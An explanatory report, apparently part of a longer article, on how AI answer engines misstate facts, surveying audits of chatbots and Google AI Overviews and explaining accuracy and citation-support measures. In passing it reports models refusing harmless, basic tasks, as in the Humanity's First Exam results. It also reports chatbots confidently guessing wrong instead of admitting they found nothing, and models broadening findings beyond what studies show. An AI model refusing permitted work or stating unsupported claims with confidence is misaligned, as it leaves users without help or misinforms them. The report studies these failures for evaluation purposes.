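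On the full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for the newsletter NEJM Journal Watch. Those experts write for other doctors, so human writers in general may do less well. The ratio of odds also overstates how much more often broad conclusions appeared. For example, going from 20 broad conclusions in 100 summaries to 65 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but the number of broad conclusions by only 3.25.

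Many of these changes are harmless, as when one model turned a finding that caffeinated coffee "did not" lead to significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat into a statement that it "does not". A more serious change occurred in a summary of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the time period.

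A summary that is too broad can also reverse a finding if the drug it describes affects two groups in opposite ways. Suppose 1,000 people take such a drug in a trial. The 900 with healthy kidneys improve by 10 points on some scale, and the 100 with kidney disease get worse by 20. The average change is (900 × 10 − 100 × 20) / 1,000, an improvement of 7 points. "The drug helps patients" describes the average fairly, but it is the opposite of what the trial found for patients with kidney disease.

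The same can happen with people who were left out of a trial, often because researchers already believed the treatment would harm them. If the paper gives that reason and the summary calls the treatment safe for "adults", a reader from the excluded group is told the opposite of the paper's warning. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters said that generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful" until one realizes that it has changed the meaning of the research.

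The most recent models in the study date from early 2025. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up on how people and models interpret such statements, found that models rated general scientific claims more highly than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, while human respondents clearly disliked them. This suggests the tendency outlasted the early 2025 models, but a preference in a survey doesn't show how a model writes summaries.

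### Questions and pages that mislead

The engine can also process every word correctly and still be misled by the question. Some questions contain a false presupposition, an untrue claim that the question takes for granted. "Why does salt raise the freezing point of water?" assumes that salt raises it, but salt lowers it. A direct answer has to accept the mistake, so a model built to be helpful may invent a reason for something that doesn't happen.

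Retrieval can add to the problem. "Salt raises the freezing point of water" and "salt lowers the freezing point of water" each have seven words and share six, so their word-count cosine is 6/7, or about 0.86. A page that makes the same mistake as the question matches it perfectly, while a correct page matches it slightly less well. Unless the system gives enough weight to page quality, a question that contains a false claim tends to retrieve pages that repeat it.

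Google published the post *AI Overviews* in May 2024, after absurd answers had spread on social media. The post discusses the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which presupposes that the right number isn't zero. Google explained that practically nobody had searched for this before and that few serious pages dealt with it. A geological software company had republished a satirical piece on the subject on its website, and the AI Overview, in Google's words, "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question".

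Satirists write the opposite of what they believe and rely on readers to recognise this. An engine that repeats their words literally therefore reverses their meaning. Republication on a geology company's website probably made the satire harder to detect, since such a site would normally be a good source on rocks. Jokes on discussion forums caused similar errors, including the advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

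In the post, Google named three usual causes of wrong Overviews: misreading the question, misreading a nuance of language on a page, and a shortage of good information. Google argued that Overviews generally don't make things up as other language-model products might, because they show only information that top web results support. The rocks answer shows the weakness of that defense, since requiring a supporting page doesn't prevent errors when the only page available is a joke.

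Google did not publish how often each cause occurred. It said that Overviews misread pages in "a small number of cases" and were about as accurate as featured snippets, but it gave no figure for either. The only rate in the post, less than one in 7 million queries, is for answers that broke its content policies, for example by being harmful or obscene, and does not measure how many were false. Google also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, and it changed how Overviews handle nonsensical questions, satire and forum posts.

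### What a better model can repair

A better model helps most when its input contains the deciding words. The best NevIR score rose from 50.6% to 77.3% in two years, and the larger Gemma models repeated fewer answers than the smaller ones. More capable models should also be better at recognizing a joke or a false presupposition when they know enough about the subject.

Better models can't recover words that an earlier step removed. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 20 reverse a claim because a list lost its negative heading, and 30 because the model misread its passage. Halving the rate of misreading would cut the reversals from 50 to 35, but a model that never misread would still produce 20. Reducing those 20 requires changing how the engine splits pages into passages.

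Dropping a study's limits from a summary is a different problem, because the text usually states them. Newer models were often worse at keeping these limits, which suggests the cause is what their training rewarded rather than a lack of ability. Even an excellent model can't make up for missing sources. If the only material on a question is satire or guesswork, it has to rely on its own knowledge or tell the user that it found no good answer.

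## How often the answers are wrong

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Auditors measure it by asking an answer engine a set of questions and comparing each reply with a known answer or an expert's judgment. Published error rates range from about 2% to over 60%, and much of that variation comes from what the auditors asked and how they scored the replies.

### How refusals change the rate

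Suppose two engines receive the same 100 questions. Engine A gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and leaves the other 20 unanswered. Engine B answers all 100 and gets 70 right and 30 wrong.

| How the auditor treats a refusal | Accuracy of engine A | Accuracy of engine B |
|---|---|---|
| As an error | 60 of 100 (60%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Left out of the count | 60 of 80 (75%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| As a correct response | 80 of 100 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

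Engine B wins under the first rule and loses under the other two. Each rule has a weakness. If refusals aren't counted, an engine that answers one easy question and declines 99 scores 100%. If refusals earn credit, an engine that never answers also scores 100%. If refusals count as errors, "I don't know" is as bad as a false statement, although the technicians in the hard drive example lost one hour by having no answer and could lose 50 hours to a wrong one.

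Whether chatbots seem to be getting better or worse can depend on whether refusals count as failures. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly gives chatbots prompts based on false news claims and checks whether each chatbot repeats the claim, debunks it or refuses to engage. Between August 2024 and August 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of responses that repeated the claim rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. The share that debunked the claim therefore rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots spread more falsehoods and also corrected more of them because they had stopped refusing. The failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count as failures, but rose from 26% to 35% if they are left out. NewsGuard emphasized the harm, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025)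 quotes its view that "eschewing caution has had a real cost".

A more recent NewsGuard audit counts refusals as failures. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. They attributed the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots refusing questions on topics Beijing considers sensitive. Because a refusal neither debunks nor confirms a claim, 53% is a poor estimate of how often these chatbots spread propaganda.

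### Finding a news article from an excerpt

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight chatbots with web search. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked every chatbot for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They graded the responses by hand on whether the article, publisher and address were right.

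The chatbots answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signaled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more right than their free equivalents but also more wrong, mostly because they gave definite answers where the free versions did not.

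These figures are weak evidence of how often a chatbot misinforms someone who asks an ordinary question. A response with the right article and a broken link counted as partially incorrect, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, which probably accounts for much of its 94% error rate. Some publishers had blocked some of the chatbots' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In those cases the researchers expected the chatbot to say that it couldn't find the article. Many guessed instead, and this finding is the most likely to matter beyond this task. The researchers ran each query only once, on products that their makers have since replaced.

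### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger study of ordinary news questions. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real audience questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" They collected the answers in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. The ratings excluded refusals, but the chatbots refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full study, so including them would barely have changed the results.

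The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Both figures include problems other than factual errors. The most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, including those that gave no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, but the difference was almost entirely due to its sourcing. All four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, from 18% to 22%.

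Many of the inaccurate answers were out of date. Several chatbots named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, on 362 answers. It compared those results with its own 237 answers from the second round and found that the share with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance with so few answers in the second round. The comparison may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones.

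The raters worked for the broadcasters whose reporting the chatbots summarized, and the EBU uses the results to argue that publishers should have more control over their content. This gave the raters a reason to be strict, although they also knew the stories better than most outsiders.

In a 2026 study of newer chatbots, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 36% is higher than the EBU's 20%, but it counts any factual error, however small, and covers a single contentious subject.

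### Google's AI Overviews and the Oumi study

The AI startup Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches for The New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The searches came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers for testing language models. AI Overviews answered correctly 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to *Google AI Overviews*, Search Engine Land's summary of the Times article.

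Webb (2026) described the study's method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program ran each search, expanded the Overview, took a screenshot and converted the image to text. It also collected the passages the citations linked to. GPT-5 then compared the Overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

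The February figure comes from 1,609 Overviews, or 37% of the searches. Oumi included only those whose citations all pointed to specific passages it could find on the page. Of these, 1,472 answered the question correctly, but 842 of the correct answers, more than half, contained at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support.

The change between the two rounds is less certain, because only 158 questions produced an Overview that Oumi could assess both times. On those questions, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, a gain of about eight, while correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of all answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* and Search Engine Land both give 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. If they took the figures from this comparison, those shares should be about 42% and 60%, which is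 still an increase.

Oumi also graded only the answer to the question asked. One Overview gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date, and it would still count as correct. The share of Overviews with no false statements must therefore be lower than 91%.

### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". One objection was that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, so a correct Overview can be marked wrong. Google prefers a version with about a quarter of the questions, which its own researchers checked. Webb replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. But three points is a third of the Overviews' 9% error rate. If SimpleQA's answer were wrong for 3% of the questions and the Overview were right each time, about 48 of the 137 Overviews marked wrong would be correct,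 and the error rate would fall to 5.5%.

Google also objected, with good reason, that SimpleQA's questions are unlike what people search for. The Decoder points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, and intended the set for models without web access. The error rate on these questions is probably higher than the rate on everyday searches, but nobody outside Google has the data to work out by how much.

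Others doubted that one AI model can grade another. Oumi checked a small sample by hand, including 25 correct Overviews, and found that HallOumi made few mistakes. Comparing an answer with a known name or date is easy for a model, so the accuracy figure is fairly reliable. The support figure is less reliable because Oumi couldn't see what Google had given Gemini to read. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used text elsewhere on a cited page, or pages it didn't cite.

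The most quoted estimate drawn from the study, that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong, is also the least reliable, because it assumes that every search produces an Overview. Search Engine Land reached it by applying the study's error rate to Google's five trillion searches a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. If Overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, the rate Xu and colleagues measured for trending searches, the estimate would fall to about 7 million an hour. That figure still applies the error rate for hard trivia to searches for sports scores and shops.

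### Questions built on propaganda

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that the US public broadcaster NPR designed with NewsGuard and published in August 2026. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did better than the search engines. One question, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", was about a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled, so it took a falsehood for granted, like the question about salt in the previous section. All six chatbots caught the error.

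*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of their 180 answers and failed to challenge it in 12, or 7%. Of the 120 first pages of results from four search engines, 18, or 15%, failed. The 62 AI summaries above those results debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google showed a summary for all but three questions, and its summaries were mostly right. Bing showed one for fewer than half, and most of those failed.

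NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information. A page with one accurate link among several false ones passed, even though a reader might well have clicked a false one. This rule favored search results, which makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. But the test had only 30 questions, so a few unusual ones could shift every figure.

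The result also fits NewsGuard's audit from the same month better than it first appears to. Western chatbots failed 24% of the time in NewsGuard's audit and 7% of the time in NPR's test. But NewsGuard counted every answer that didn't debunk the claim as a failure, and by that rule about a quarter of the answers in NPR's test would fail too.

Google's spokesperson Davis Thompson objected that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links, and that such queries are "rare". But an engine may most need to be right on rare queries, because they often have little reliable coverage. Abu-Fadel cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues on false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the rest.

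### Being right every time

An audit with only one trial per question can't show whether an engine would give the same answer again. Google's Overviews can differ between identical searches made seconds apart, according to The Decoder, so two people who ask the same thing may get opposite answers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability in 18 language models. The models had no web search, so the results describe only the part of an answer engine that writes the answer. The researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used those answers to calculate how often it would get a whole group right if it answered each variant four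 times.

On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. On average, they got all 16 answers in a group right only 86% of the time. The lowest score was 80.5%, for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the highest was 92.4%, for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right with probability p on each independent try gets 16 in a row right with probability p^16, which is about 61% for p = 0.97. The real figure is much higher because a model's mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. A model that always failed 3% of the questions and never failed the rest would complete about 0.97^4, or 89%, of the groups. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions that it failed in only some runs. Asking again can therefore reveal that an answer is unstable, but it won't reveal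 an error that the model makes every time.

Smaller differences between models also grow under the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole groups. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures because they think a model shouldn't refuse a harmless, basic task. Counting refusals as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

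About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters little to someone typing a technical question. The top nine models answered every question in a text-only group correctly 83% to 97% of the time. Models still made mistakes with text, and in 8% of all wrong answers, they accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail.

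### Why the figures differ so much

| Audit | Published | Task | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, in CJR | March 2025 | Identify an article from an excerpt | An incorrect article, publisher or link | Over 60% |
| EBU and BBC | October 2025 | Answer a news question | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Oumi, in Webb | April 2026 | Answer a hard factual question | A wrong answer to the question | 9% |
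| NPR and NewsGuard, in Abu-Fadel | August 2026 | Respond to a question based on a falsehood (chatbots) | No challenge to the falsehood | 7% |
| Kelly and colleagues | November 2026 | Solve an easy puzzle, one try (top five models) | A wrong answer or a refusal | 2–4% |

The error rates fall with every row, but each row covers a different task, so the table can't show how much of the fall is due to better models. Newer models do perform better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 93.4% on a single try in Humanity's First Exam, compared with 85.7% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

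The difficulty of the question can matter more than the choice of chatbot. In the EBU study, 48% of four chatbots' answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the same chatbots' answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots had the most trouble with fast-moving stories, such as the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, and with questions that mix fact and opinion.

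The way auditors choose questions raises most of these rates. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an early panel had failed it, much as OpenAI did for SimpleQA. NPR used only questions designed around falsehoods. The EBU's core questions were closer to what people really ask, but each included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few users would add.

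Errors in the answer key are common even in careful work. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that had passed a test on human volunteers, and threw out 115 because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, problems with automatic grading, or variants that changed the task. Someone who tests an answer engine without such a check may blame the engine for mistakes in the test. Answer keys for news can also go out of date, since a death toll that is correct on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday.

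### What people would have found otherwise

An error rate of 9% isn't enough to decide whether to stop using AI Overviews. The Decoder objects that the Oumi study never tested whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results, and web pages contain mistakes too. The Overviews would leave people better informed if those working through the links got 80% of the SimpleQA questions right, but worse informed if they got 95% right. Nobody has measured how well people do with the links on the questions that Oumi used.

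The same gap weakens the EBU study, which doesn't compare the answers with what readers understand after searching for themselves. The Tow Center's test did use ordinary Google searches, but the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The test therefore can't fairly estimate how well Google does in general.

NPR's test is the best exception, because the chatbots and the search engines answered the same questions. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, also gave NPR a human comparison, saying that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

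*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026) compares Overviews with ordinary search results collected over a week in January 2026. The searches covered the theories that aircraft trails, or "chemtrails", are a secret program to alter the weather and that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, are a plot to control residents. The Overviews generally debunked both theories, if only briefly, but 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The ordinary results included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories outright.

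In Humanity's First Exam, four volunteers tried one question from each group without a calculator or any other tool. They were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that stayed in the test. The best models scored higher on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask the volunteers to answer each question 16 times, so it is unknown whether people would be right every time more or less often than the models.

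### Inversions among the errors

None of these audits counts inverted claims separately, so they don't measure how often an answer engine states the opposite of the truth, but their examples show that it happens. When asked whether the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, while linking to the organization's site, which lists him as a member. Gemini gave the Finnish broadcaster Yle an answer stating that NASA astronauts "have not been stuck in space", when two of them had spent nine months on the International Space Station because of a fault in their spacecraft. It also gave the BBC an answer stating that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in the UK, although the new law banned selling and supplying them, not buying them.

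Other errors in the same audits are wrong details. One Overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1987 instead of 1986, and another misnamed the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. SimpleQA asks mostly for names, dates and numbers, which leaves little room for reversals, so they probably make up a smaller share of its errors than of errors on questions such as "Is this drive hot-swappable?"

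NPR's figure for chatbots comes closest to measuring how often answers reverse a claim. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged in 7% of their answers. An answer that explains why Ukraine bombed the monastery, for example, has swapped the attacker and the victim. But some of the 30 stories may have been made up entirely, with no true claim to reverse, and all of them came from people who were trying to deceive. Technical documentation is rarely written to deceive, but it has more conditions and exceptions that an answer can leave out.

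## Whether the cited pages support the answer

A correct answer can still contain claims that its cited pages don't support, as more than half of the correct AI Overviews did in the Oumi study. A reader can't confirm such a claim by following the links, so researchers measure support separately from accuracy.

### Citation precision and recall

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) introduced two measures of how well an answer engine's citations support its statements. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations.

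Suppose an answer about a hard drive makes four statements and lists three sources:

| Statement | Manual | Data sheet | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drive holds 8 terabytes. | Cited, supports it | Cited, supports it | Not cited, no support |
| The drive is hot-swappable. | Cited, no support | Cited, supports it | Not cited, no support |
| The warranty lasts five years. | Not cited, supports it | Not cited, no support | Cited, no support |
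| The drive is quieter than the older model. | Not cited, no support | Not cited, no support | Not cited, no support |

Three of the answer's five citations support their statements, so its precision is 60%. Its citations fully support two of its four statements, so its recall is 50%. The warranty statement doesn't count as supported, even though the manual supports it, because its link goes to the review.

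An engine can have high citation precision and low recall, or the reverse. If it makes ten statements and attaches one correct citation, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. Citing every source for every sentence would raise recall but lower precision.

Neither measure distinguishes a page that doesn't mention a claim from one that contradicts it. If the manual stated that the drive must not be removed from a running server, the scores in the example would stay the same. The statement about hot-swapping would still count as fully supported because the data sheet supports it.

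Liu, Zhang and Liang had people rate the answers of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reports that, on average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% across the four engines. These figures describe products that ran on much older models.

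Some evaluations now count contradicting citations separately. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions that had no contradicting citations in an automatic evaluation, the best result among 50 entries. But it came last of 17 for the acceptability of its answers, with 24 of 30 passing.

### Automating the check

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues automated this kind of scoring in DeepTRACE. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine search tools and deep research agents. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and marked those that addressed the question. DeepTRACE then built two grids like the table above, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources supported it. GPT-5 filled in the second grid by comparing statements with the full text of the pages, making about 80,000 judgments.

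With 1 for yes and 0 for no in each cell, C for the citation grid and S for the support grid, two of the scores are:

- citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC
- citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

The multiplication goes cell by cell, so the numerator counts the correct citations. Accuracy is the same as citation precision. Thoroughness measures the share of available supporting links that the answer includes, so it is not the same as recall. The answer in the hard drive example cites three of the four such links, so its thoroughness is 75%.

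A third score is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, whether or not the answer cites that source. In the example, only the statement about noise lacks support, so the score is 25%.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
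| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% | 5.6% |

The last two columns cover 168 debate questions, many of them slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided if it lacked statements for one of the two sides. It counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and GPT-5 rated its tone at the highest of five confidence levels. Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided but never overconfident, because they hedged. Perplexity's ordinary search tool was one-sided on more than 83% of the questions and used very confident language on more than 90%.

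GPT-5 deep research produced an argument for banning bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and an argument against a ban when asked why it shouldn't be. Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions because of one word in the question. But a one-sided answer isn't always a fault, because giving both sides equal standing misleads the reader when the evidence is settled.

To test the AI judge, two people checked 100 pairs of statements and sources. The correlation between their judgments and GPT-5's was 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. If the people and GPT-5 had each marked half of the pairs as supported, they would have agreed on 81 of them. The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.72, for judgments of confidence, which were tested on 100 answers.

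Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those citations should lead to a page that supports the statement. But only about seven statements per report counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, there would be only about one supported relevant statement in every six reports. Both percentages can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to sentences that GPT-5 had classed as filler, although it had been told that cited sentences are almost always substantive. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table and 40.3% in its text. The lead of GPT-5 deep research is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

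### Google's AI Overviews, claim by claim

Xu and colleagues checked many more answers, the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared for their 55,393 trending queries in 19 categories. They used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model from xAI, to split the Overviews into atomic claims and compare each claim with the full text of every cited page they could collect. They excluded 92 Overviews that had no claims or cited only social media, which left 98,020 claims in 7,491 Overviews.

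| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it in broader or less exact terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The first two groups, which Xu and colleagues call consistent, make up 89.0% of the claims. This measure is more lenient than citation recall because any page cited in the Overview could support a claim, even if its link was beside a different sentence. The Vague label also covered some weak support. For example, one Overview said the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., but the page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

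The 2,609 contradicted claims average 0.35 per Overview, or about one for every three Overviews. The share of Overviews with a contradicted claim may be lower, because some may contain several. If each Overview had 13 claims and the contradictions were scattered at random, about 30% of Overviews would contain at least one (1 − 0.973^13).

The real share is probably lower, because problems cluster in the same Overviews. If inconsistent claims were scattered at random, only about 22% of Overviews would have none. In fact 41.9% had none, while 64 Overviews had no consistent claims. Even with this clustering, a rate of 11% per claim left 58.1% of Overviews with at least one inconsistent claim.

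Consistency varied by topic:

| Topic | Overviews collected | Consistent claims | Without live-data queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 74 | 94.8% | – |
| Politics | 162 | 93.7% | – |
| Science | 622 | 91.8% | – |
| Business and finance | 880 | 91.4% | – |
| Technology | 86 | – | 89.4% |
| Jobs and education | 43 | 76.9% | 87.7% |
| Shopping | 23 | – | 85.9% |
| Climate | 128 | 48.2% | – |

Climate scored low because most of its queries were about the weather, and the forecasts had often changed before the researchers captured the pages. Queries about school closures had the same problem in jobs and education. Without such queries, every topic except climate falls between 85.9% and 94.8%. Google may apply stricter rules to health, but the health figure comes from only 74 Overviews on trending subjects and may not hold for rarer medical questions.

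### Why 2.7% is not the inversion rate

The 2.7% includes wrong dates and prices as well as reversals, and Xu and colleagues didn't count the reversals separately. They did specifically tell Grok to mark a claim Incorrect if it had swapped two values between two things, which is one form of reversal.

Live data and missing pages both inflate the count of contradicted claims. The researchers didn't collect social media or video pages, and 54.7% of the contradicted claims came from Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the claims would count as Ambiguous, because another cited page would still contradict them. That would leave 1,182 contradicted claims, or 1.2% of all claims.

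The method could also miss reversed advice, because Grok was instructed to leave out advice and recommendations to the reader. "Avoid high-fat foods" and the list of things to do after a seizure might therefore never have been checked. This matters most for health, where a reversed instruction can do more harm than a reversed fact.

In a sample of 100 Overviews, human reviewers found that Grok had also failed to extract 273 facts, about one in six. In the paper's example, an Overview named four television channels that would show a football draft, but the list of extracted claims leaves out ESPN.

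The checking stage did well in a small test. Reviewers examined 20 verdicts for each label and agreed with 98 of the 100, including all 20 marked Incorrect. The two mistaken verdicts, one Clear and one Vague, were both too generous. One mistake in 20 is too few to give a reliable rate, but if 5% of the 87,204 consistent verdicts were too generous, that would be about 4,360 claims, more than the total marked Incorrect. Many of those would only be weaker matches than their labels suggest, though even a small share of hidden contradictions would noticeably change the Incorrect total.

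A sentence can also pass the check if it omits a condition, as the spring weedkiller sentence does, or if the Overview copied an error from its source. The true inversion rate could therefore be above or below 2.7%.

### How strict the checker is

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked medical answers with an earlier automatic system, SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote a question from a medical text, and the model under test answered it in two or three sentences with web addresses. The system then split the answer into medical facts and looked for each one in the cited pages. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4's judgments of sources matched those of doctors 88% of the time.

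Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues quote this range as a share of statements, which would be a much worse result. A response is fully supported only if every statement in it is, so a response with four statements, each with an independent 80% chance of being supported, would be fully supported only 41% of the time (0.8^4). The comparison with AI Overviews is also unfair because the models are older, and most of those in the preprint apparently had to supply web addresses without searching the web.

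The choice of checker can change the result several-fold, as Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) found with videos in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for claims backed by YouTube videos and collected 11,943 claims that each cited a single video. Three models then compared the claims with the videos' transcripts, titles, descriptions and upload dates.

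| Checker | Unsupported claims, by subject area | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | Details absent from the video |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | Details absent from the video |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | Overstatement |

Most of the gap comes from overstatement, where a claim is broader or more certain than the video supports. GPT-5.2 classified 60% to 66% of the claims it judged unsupported as overstatements. One of the two human reviewers accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected, so reasonable checkers can disagree about what counts as a fair summary.

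Outright contradictions were rare whichever model checked the claims. GPT-5.2 classified 9% of the unsupported claims on general subjects as contradictions, or about 1.7% of all claims on those subjects. Gemini 3 Flash found about 21 among 7,084 medical claims, or 0.3%. These figures don't establish how often an engine reverses a claim made in a video, because a claim that drops a condition may be counted as an overstatement instead. Some of the rejected claims were supported by something shown on screen. When Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini the video itself for a sample of 1,028 claims, half of them previously judged unsupported, about 125 changed to supported.

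Testing a checker on easy mistakes can make it look better than it is. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports on a checker set to catch 90% of wrong citations when the wrong passage came from elsewhere in the same paper. At that setting, it caught only 37% of the harder cases that people had labeled as unsupported. Cutting off each cited passage at a fixed length before checking it also raised the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

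### Checking that conditions survive

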